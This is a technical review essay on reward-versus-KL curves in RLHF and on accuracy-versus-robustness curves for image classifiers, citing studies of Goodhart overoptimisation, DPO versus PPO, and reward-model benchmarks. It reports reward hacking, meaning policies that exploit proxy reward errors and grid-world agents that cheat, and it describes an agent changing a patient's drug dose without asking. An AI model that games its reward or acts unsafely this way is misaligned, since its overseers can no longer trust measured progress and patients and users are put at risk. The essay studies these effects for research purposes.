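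Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each PPO step changes the policy left by the previous step. Some changes to a policy also raise its KL without affecting any reward. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A developer who judged by KL efficiency alone would have preferred best-of-n despite its lower peak.

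The proxy and gold curves differ even more clearly in an experiment with the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths. At a given KL, a penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. The usual plot of proxy score against KL therefore made training with a penalty look better, although training without one and stopping early could reach the same gold scores. Gao (posting as leogao) guessed on a forum that penalised runs need many more steps to reach a given KL and that the extra steps may exploit the proxy further. The finding about the penalty is less certain than the others. Gao had seen it again in other environments, but also had some evidence that it didn't appear with other training settings.

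Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α mostly to regressional Goodhart effects. They attribute the eventual decline in gold reward, which β governs, mostly to extremal Goodhart effects, because well-behaved noise alone would never reverse the rise. Their formula also predicts that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times during optimization would add βd log k to the final gold reward, but they did not test this.

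The gold model is also only a stand-in for human raters. It can't show when raters prefer an answer that merely looks good, and leogao thought such gaps between labels and intentions plausibly account for most of the difficulty.

### How much KL is worth spending?

A newer study uses much larger models and asks how the amount of preference data changes the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

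σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold rewards, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum limits how far the policy can search. The second limits how much the comparisons can teach it about which answers are good. Once KL exceeds the second term, moving further can't raise the ceiling, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

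Aouad and colleagues' experiments fit this well. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. If the peak were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The pattern held for both best-of-n and tilted policies, although they approximated the tilted policies by reweighting sampled answers rather than running reinforcement learning.

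On the right side of a reward-versus-KL plot, further optimisation may therefore be useless or harmful. The KL value at which this begins depends on the reward model's training data and can also depend on the model being trained. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports on training three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised at KL values where the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models did not collapse.

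### Rare behaviours are cheap in KL

KL is an average, so a policy can change the frequency of a rare behaviour by a large factor while KL stays small. Suppose the starting model gives dangerous instructions in 0.1% of its answers. Best-of-4 sampling, which generates four drafts and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a KL of at most 0.64 nats. Even if the reward model scores dangerous instructions highest, they can appear in the final answer only if at least one of the four drafts contains them. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁴, or just under 0.4%. More generally, the formula that Beirami and colleagues derive for the best-of-n policy implies that no answer can become more than n times as likely.

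Now take a policy that gives dangerous instructions 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its KL divergence is

0.1 × log(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.999) = 0.46 − 0.09 = 0.37 nats.

This policy's KL is a little over half that of best-of-4, yet it is at least 25 times as likely to give dangerous instructions. These instructions became 100 times as common, but KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 4.6, and just a tenth of the answers contribute that amount. If the reward model scored the dangerous answers highly, the policy could even have a better position on the plot than best-of-4.

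### Catastrophic Goodhart

The problem is worse if the reward model gives a few rare answers enormous scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

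To see why, suppose a policy's probability of getting a reward above some large t rises from P(t) to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because the probability c/t is multiplied by rewards larger than t. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(t)). If P(t) is 1/t³ and c is 10, then at t = 1,000, 1% of answers get rewards above t and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, one in 100,000 answers does, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. It keeps falling as t increases. With an exponential tail, P(t) = exp(−t), the KL divergence is about 10 nats at t = 1,000 and doesn't fall as t increases.

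If the true value V has light tails, a policy with almost no KL from the starting model can't have a much higher V. So when errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies with almost no KL have arbitrarily high measured reward but little or no improvement in V. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem proves that such policies exist, but whether PPO would find them depends on how training unfolds. A reward with an upper limit rules out the unlimited case.

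If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the optimal policy grows without bound as the KL penalty shrinks. Independence matters because this result can fail even when the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which only mediocre answers have errors, and those errors vary widely. At very high proxy scores, mediocre answers with large positive errors outnumber the good ones, and the average true value returns to its starting level.

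To see which case applies, they tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal for the Pythia model, but the distribution for Starling was ambiguous. When Llama 7B-chat generated the text, Starling's scores were also approximately normal. A search for high-scoring sequences found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it. Producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02.

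This is reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the space, and a light-tailed total doesn't strictly prove that the error is light-tailed. But it doesn't explain Gao and colleagues' results, because independent, light-tailed errors would not make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the score probably fell because errors and true value are not independent. Answers that exploit the reward model may also tend to be bad.

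### Problems in measuring KL

A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate KL from samples. The usual estimator, k1, is the log-ratio of the trained policy's probability for an answer to the starting policy's. It is correct on average but noisy, and single values can be negative. A popular alternative, k3, is w − 1 − log w, where w is the starting policy's probability for an answer divided by the trained policy's. Because w averages 1, k3 is also correct on average, and it is never negative. A third common estimator, k2, is half the square of k1 and is accurate only when the policies are close together.

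The noise can be large compared with the differences on a plot. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) tests a noise-reducing estimator on a language model trained to write with a particular sentiment. Single-sample estimates still had a standard deviation of 2.05 nats, which a further refinement reduced only to 1.90. Averaging 1,000 independent samples would reduce the 2.05 to about 0.06, so using enough samples can solve the problem, but a plot based on a few dozen answers can't separate methods that differ by a tenth of a nat.

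During training, a KL estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. Programmers often add a KL estimate to the training loss and let software compute the gradient. For k1, that gradient averages zero, because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no KL penalty. Subtracting k1 from the reward works correctly, while k3 gives a biased gradient in either place. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that k2 in the loss gives the right gradient, even though its estimate of the KL is biased.

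*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) names TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training projects, among those that these mistakes might affect. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) lists DeepSeekMath as using the k3 estimator and Kimi k1.5 as using k2, so two papers that report the same β may have applied different penalties. A fair plot should use each finished policy's KL, measured with the same unbiased estimator on the same prompts, rather than the nominal β.

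### Alternatives to KL

Some divergences are more sensitive than KL to rare behaviours. The chi-squared divergence, for example, averages the squared relative change in each answer's probability, so a hundredfold increase counts for much more than it does under KL's logarithm. Mroueh shows that best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is about 1.3 for n = 4. The policy that gives dangerous instructions 10% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of 9.8, much higher than best-of-4, even though its KL divergence is lower.

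Other proposals measure the change from the reference policy differently. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces KL with a distance that depends on which tokens the probability moves between, so switching to a word with a similar meaning can count as a smaller change than switching to an unrelated one. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) develops theory for a broad family of divergences that includes KL.

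Using a different divergence still doesn't distinguish a good change from a bad one if both move the policy equally far. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four small grid worlds where an agent can earn reward by cheating. It compares a safe starting policy, a cheating policy and a policy trained on the true reward, and checks whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. The penalties are based on divergences between how often the policies visit each state. For one type of agent, no weight worked for either a KL or a chi-squared penalty in three of the four worlds, in any of ten training runs. In the fourth world, both penalties worked in every run. For another type of agent, the chi-squared penalty worked in between 0% and 60% of runs, depending on the world.

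*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for improving the reward itself and calls KL control a "last-resort hedge". It also notes that some recent methods for training models to reason drop the KL penalty entirely. These methods use rules to check answers, so there is less reason to distrust a high reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) similarly concludes that, in sampling, a larger KL is desirable when the reward model is accurate, and that only errors in the reward model are a reason to limit it. If a reward checks whether a mathematical answer is correct, a method that needs more KL to reach the same score may be no worse than one that needs less.

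## Has a better reward-versus-KL curve meant a better or safer model?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) beat PPO on a reward-versus-KL plot in 2023, and researchers have since compared the two on much harder tasks. DPO trains a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Solving the formula for the tilted policy for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

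The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the term with Z cancels. DPO therefore uses the model's own log-ratios in place of rewards and adjusts the model to minimise

−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)]),

where w is the answer people preferred, l is the one they rejected, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

### DPO against PPO

On the film-review task, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL and that its curve "strictly dominates" PPO's. DPO even beat a version of PPO trained on the true reward. That version must therefore have fallen short of the best possible curve because of poor optimisation, which better PPO code could in principle fix.

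At first, DPO's lead over PPO held on harder tasks. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's, and human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%. The evidence from dialogue was weaker because Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, as the only PPO model available did no better than an untrained one.

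Later papers reused the film-review plot to promote successors to DPO. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a better frontier than DPO's on that plot, and *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) reports higher reward at low KL for a new loss function.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite ranking on dialogue and programming tasks. GPT-4 preferred PPO's dialogue answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and rated the rest as ties. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems before preference training, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. The DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. An iterative version of DPO, which repeatedly collects new answers from the current model, solved 3.2%.

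Part of their explanation is that DPO's loss contains only the answers in the preference data. Suppose a model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. Any policy that never answers B then minimizes the loss, including one that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. PPO rules this policy out because it samples answers from the model during training and applies the KL penalty to them. In a small synthetic experiment, DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the data didn't contain that answer.

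The other part is tuning. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, the starting model solved 38.6%, and training with a basic PPO setup reduced this to 18.0%. Normalising the training signal brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the trained one raised it to 44.4%. Someone who tested only the basic setup would have concluded that PPO makes the model worse.

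DPO may still be better than PPO at the film-review task, for which Rafailov and colleagues did tune their PPO baseline. But the ranking didn't carry over to tasks where the model had to produce something difficult. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found only a small difference between the two methods in *RewardBench 2*. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before preference training and 60.3 after DPO. Their best PPO model did better, but they had tried 17 reward models and kept the best checkpoint from each. Most of the decent reward models led to about the same score as DPO.

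### DPO can also overoptimise

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, still show the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

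Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew for all three methods. Runs with a weak KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and its 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or none. The 1-billion-parameter models started to decline almost immediately. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

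Adding a length penalty changed the curve of win rate against KL but didn't prevent the decline, and it lowered win rates at low KL. The model's training statistics also didn't help in choosing a checkpoint. For DPO and SLiC, win rates had little or no relationship to how accurately the model's implicit rewards ranked pairs of answers. IPO showed a weak relationship, but it disappeared among models of the same size.

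### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the trained model?

A reward-versus-KL plot depends on the reward model, which developers usually choose by its accuracy on a benchmark, meaning how often it scores the best of several answers highest. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) checked this measure against human judgments of chatbots trained using the reward models. They had nine well-regarded reward models score the same 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each model's scores to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

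The best copy had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, which on the usual rating scale means the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine copies rated slightly below the original model's 1178, although the differences were within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated copy.

Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with these ratings. PPE, the benchmark Frick and colleagues proposed, reached a correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, however, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the best of many candidate metrics tends to look better than it is. In the scores Frick and colleagues published, the reward model with the higher average accuracy on questions with checkable answers produced the higher-rated chatbot in 22 of the 32 pairs without ties, or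 69%.

A reward model's score on its worst category of prompts predicted the ratings better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that, during training, a language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

Malik and colleagues' benchmark, RewardBench 2, tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four, mostly for new prompts written by people. They compared benchmark scores with results from two uses of a reward model. With best-of-16 sampling, the scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks. With PPO, the benchmark identified poor reward models, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results.

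Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly with PPO because their developers had built them from a different model than the one PPO was training. All derived from Llama 3.1, but the reward models started from Meta's chat version and the policy from Tulu 3, another group's fine-tuned version. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than download the reward model. Other benchmarks showed the same contrast between best-of-n and PPO.

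### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. PPO and similar methods also use the sizes of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. The time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least as fast as v^(−1/3), where v is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. Putting all reward models on a common scale doesn't solve the problem, because a reward model may reserve its large gaps for answers that the policy almost never writes.

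To test this, they trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying how many of the training comparisons used the policy's own answers. A larger reward model played the part of the true reward. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the true reward's gaps without changing its order. Four of the six show the pattern:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset |
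|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to including a perfectly accurate reward model with compressed rewards, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively. Still, training with that model increased true reward more slowly than training with much less accurate ones, and for the first few passes some imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward.

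The more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL, so they would look better on a plot of true reward against KL even when the policy improved more slowly during training. A developer with a small training budget might therefore prefer a reward model with a worse curve. Accuracy matters more with a large budget, because the gains from inaccurate reward models level off sooner and may reverse.

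Errors in a reward model can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified policy in which each answer's log-score rises at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 39% and a bad one 60%, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.205, so the mediocre answer's score initially rises about 14 times as fast as the excellent one's, and training can stall once the policy settles on the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer's score rises.

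Shang and colleagues also show that many errors barely affect training, such as those on answers the policy almost never produces. They used this analysis to weight the errors in a benchmark by how much they harm training. The weighted scores usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

### The newest reward-model studies

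In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026), the more accurate judges usually gave worse results when used for training. The judges were language models that compared two short stories. Some reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. Both kinds learned from the verdicts of a larger "gold" judge, and the reasoning judges agreed with it more often at every size tested. But when each judge supplied the preferences for training a story-writing model, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. With a judge and a writer of 4 billion parameters each, the peak was 961 for the verdict-only judge and 803 for the reasoning judge.

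Among judges that didn't write out their reasoning, larger ones generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. Size was therefore informative within this design, but accuracy ranked judges with and without written reasoning in the wrong order, much as a surrogate endpoint can work for one class of drugs and fail for another.

Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the written reasoning may not explain the result. Like the winning judges, the gold judge gives verdicts without reasoning, and it may share their blind spots. It agreed with the vote-based labels on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but this is weak evidence that it is reliable on stories from an optimised model. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

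Several groups are now trying to build benchmarks that predict training results. *R-Align* (2026) evaluates the reasons a judge gives as well as its verdict. On one dataset, this score correlated at 0.947 with the quality of the trained models, compared with 0.366 for verdict accuracy alone. However, the judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would make almost any correlation with accuracy weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks have.

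### Is the model with the better curve safer?

A direct test would compare models trained with two methods at the same reward and KL, counting how often each model helps with a harmful request, flatters the user or cheats on a task. None of the studies above did this, so they offer little evidence on whether a better curve makes a model safer. The test would be most informative for methods that fall short of the best possible curve or use different reward models, since two methods close to the best curve for the same reward model would differ little, except perhaps in rare behaviours.

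The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues' experiment on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in several ways and scored the answers with the dataset's official evaluation models, which they had not used in training. The helpfulness scores are relative to a published reference model.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
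|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

PPO looks far safer than plain DPO, but changes to DPO's starting model and data moved its safety rate by more than 40 points. The final round of iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful. The choice of algorithm alone is therefore a poor guide to safety. Xu and colleagues did not match the models on reward or KL, so the table can't show whether a better curve would have predicted these differences in safety and helpfulness.

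### A frontier with behaviour on both axes

Some plots show safety on one axis and helpfulness on the other, instead of reward and KL. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, made such a plot for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The study used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. Before safety training, a typical agent guessed a number and changed the record, whereas the same model asked what the dose should be after training.

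Plaut used DPO to train four open models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on both at once. Two other language models scored each agent's behaviour from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness. To guard against agents learning one scorer's quirks, Plaut always tested them with the scorer whose judgments they hadn't trained on.

Gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness. A straight line relating the two explained 77% of the variation across training configurations, and no configuration clearly beat it. Training on both goals at once gave another point along the line. The order of training mattered. Agents trained for safety first and helpfulness second kept 84% of their first-stage safety gain, measured against agents trained only on helpfulness, while agents trained in the reverse order lost almost all of their helpfulness gain.

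The scoring doesn't seem to have forced this tradeoff. Plaut removed references to safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated across the training examples (R² = 0.01). An agent could get full marks on both by gathering information before acting safely. GPT-5.1 came fairly close, averaging 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety with one of the scorers, while the open model Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.55 and 1.58. The line therefore shows the results of this kind of training, and better agents already existed beyond it.

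A configuration that beat the line would have been more direct evidence of a better agent than a higher reward at the same KL, because both axes measure what the agent did. But they are still proxies, since language models assigned the scores and the tools were simulated. The study also covers only one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models. Plaut had much less data for training on both goals at once, which may explain why it found no configuration that beat the line.

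### Is the curve still useful for tuning?

A defender of the reward-versus-KL plot could argue that developers should use it only to tune one method against one fixed reward. Errors in the reward model would then affect every setting alike, so the settings with the best curve would still be the best ones.

Higher reward means a better model when the reward is close to the real goal. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments with PPO, the model was rewarded only for code that passed every test, so solving more new problems was the improvement they wanted. Each change to the basic setup improved results on the APPS benchmark. But KL from the starting model was still a doubtful guide, because staying close to that model can hold back performance on hard problems. The last change therefore let the reference model move.

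Errors in a learned reward affect some settings more than others, because stronger optimisation exploits them more. For example, Gao and colleagues' KL penalty improved the proxy curve without improving the gold score. Raychev and colleagues trained one writer with a specialised 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and another with the same judge before its specialised training. The first writer reached the higher peak gold rating, 803, but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the second was rated 542.

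A developer can still use the proxy curve to spot a training run that fails to optimise its reward at all. But to choose β or decide when to stop, they need scores from a judge that was not used in training. They need to collect those scores early and often enough to catch a peak like those in the 2024 DPO experiments, where some runs were already getting worse after a quarter of the data.

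## What does an accuracy-versus-robustness curve measure?

An experimenter can measure clean accuracy directly, but measured robust accuracy also depends on how well someone attacked the classifier.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

For a test image x and an allowed change δ, let s(x + δ) be 1 if the classifier labels the changed image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

robust accuracy = average over test images of [minimum over allowed δ of s(x + δ)].

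An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the classifier labels every allowed version of it correctly. An attack tries only some of those versions, so it can miss one that the classifier gets wrong. Measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true value, and further attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

Testing every allowed change to an image is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 allows each up to 17 settings, so a single image has up to about 10^3,780 versions. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes, so no known method is fast for every network.

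A weak attack can also put classifiers in the wrong order. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, ran several attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks they had trained with different weights on robustness. The table gives the networks' accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Network 1 (clean accuracy 88.64%) | Network 2 (clean accuracy 84.92%) |
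|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 84.41% | 81.58% |
| C&W | 84.03% | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | 59.10% | 61.38% |
| MI-FGSM | 51.26% | 57.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.90% | 56.43% |

Someone who ran only the C&W attack would conclude that network 1 dominates network 2, but under PGD, network 2 is more robust by 7.5 points. The first two attacks found so few errors that their results are close to the networks' clean accuracies. All the figures are upper bounds on true robustness, so the lowest in each column is the most accurate.

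The same attack can give different results in different software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved on the same network. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function.

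### How TRADES traces the curve

Zhang and colleagues' two networks came from TRADES, a training method built around the tradeoff. It starts from the identity

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unmodified images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that some allowed change would push across the decision boundary, where its answer switches. TRADES gives each kind of error its own term and minimises

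average over training images of [L(f(x), y) + w × maximum over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))],

where f(x) is the network's output for image x, y is the correct label, x′ is a changed version of the image, and L measures how far apart its two arguments are. (Papers write the weight w as 1/λ or β.) The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises the network if its output changes when the image does, whether or not the original output was correct. Ordinary PGD adversarial training has a single term, so it has no such weight to vary.

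Raising w moves the network along the curve. Zhang and colleagues trained networks at ten weights on CIFAR-10 and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD. Six of the ten show the pattern:

| Weight w | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

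Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, and raising it from 1 to 5 added about one. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the same sweep raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

### Is the tradeoff unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which no method can avoid the tradeoff. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are mostly noise but lean very slightly towards the label. For instance, there could be 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. Their average then has the same sign as the label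 more than 99% of the time, so a classifier that uses only this average is more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can make all the weak features point to the wrong class, while barely affecting the strong one, whose value is +1 or −1. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong for only 1%, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. Under attack, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong for 95% of inputs. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the natural ones, so it classifies at most a fifth of them correctly, which gives a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability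 p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p).

Real images may differ from Tsipras and colleagues' problem, in which the classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between CIFAR-10 training images from different classes. Even the closest pair differed by about 54 steps out of 255 in at least one colour value, while attacks are usually allowed to change each value by at most 8. If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can label each image by the nearest class, and no change of size r or less can bring the image closer to a different one. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for such data. This proof does not apply when classes overlap.

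The proof takes the location of each class as given, but a network has to learn it from a limited number of examples. Current methods do this badly. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a PGD-trained network resisted a PGD attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 6 from 48.58% to 52.32% and its clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. With PGD training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

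In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) reduced the training perturbations for images close to the decision boundary, which improved clean accuracy with almost no effect on robustness. Results like these suggest that a CIFAR-10 curve mostly shows the limits of current training methods, and that better methods could remove at least part of the tradeoff. Tsipras and colleagues allowed for this possibility, noting that even if an ideal classifier exists, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile features that robust training removes.

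### How defences fell, and the standard tests that followed

Many early defences scored very well on robustness because they broke the attack used to test them. PGD follows the gradient of the network's error to find input changes that cause mistakes. If a defence makes that gradient zero, random or erratic, PGD fails to find such changes even when many exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

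In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients and could easily fail. Zhang and colleagues report that five CIFAR-10 defences kept robust accuracies of 0%, 0%, 5%, 9% and 15% under the 2018 attacks, with the last measured at only half the usual budget. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry studied adaptive attacks, which a tester designs by hand to target how one particular defence works. Wang and colleagues say that most defences based on older approaches such as defensive distillation, feature squeezing, randomisation and input denoising have since failed against adaptive attacks.

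Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and a defence's own developers have little reason to do it well. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automatic alternative that combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it, because attacks with the same success rate can succeed on different images.

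According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and often found that earlier robustness estimates were more than 10 points too high. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, then adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. By 2022, RobustBench covered more than 120 defences and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside its best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack was still the leaderboard's standard tool in September 2026.

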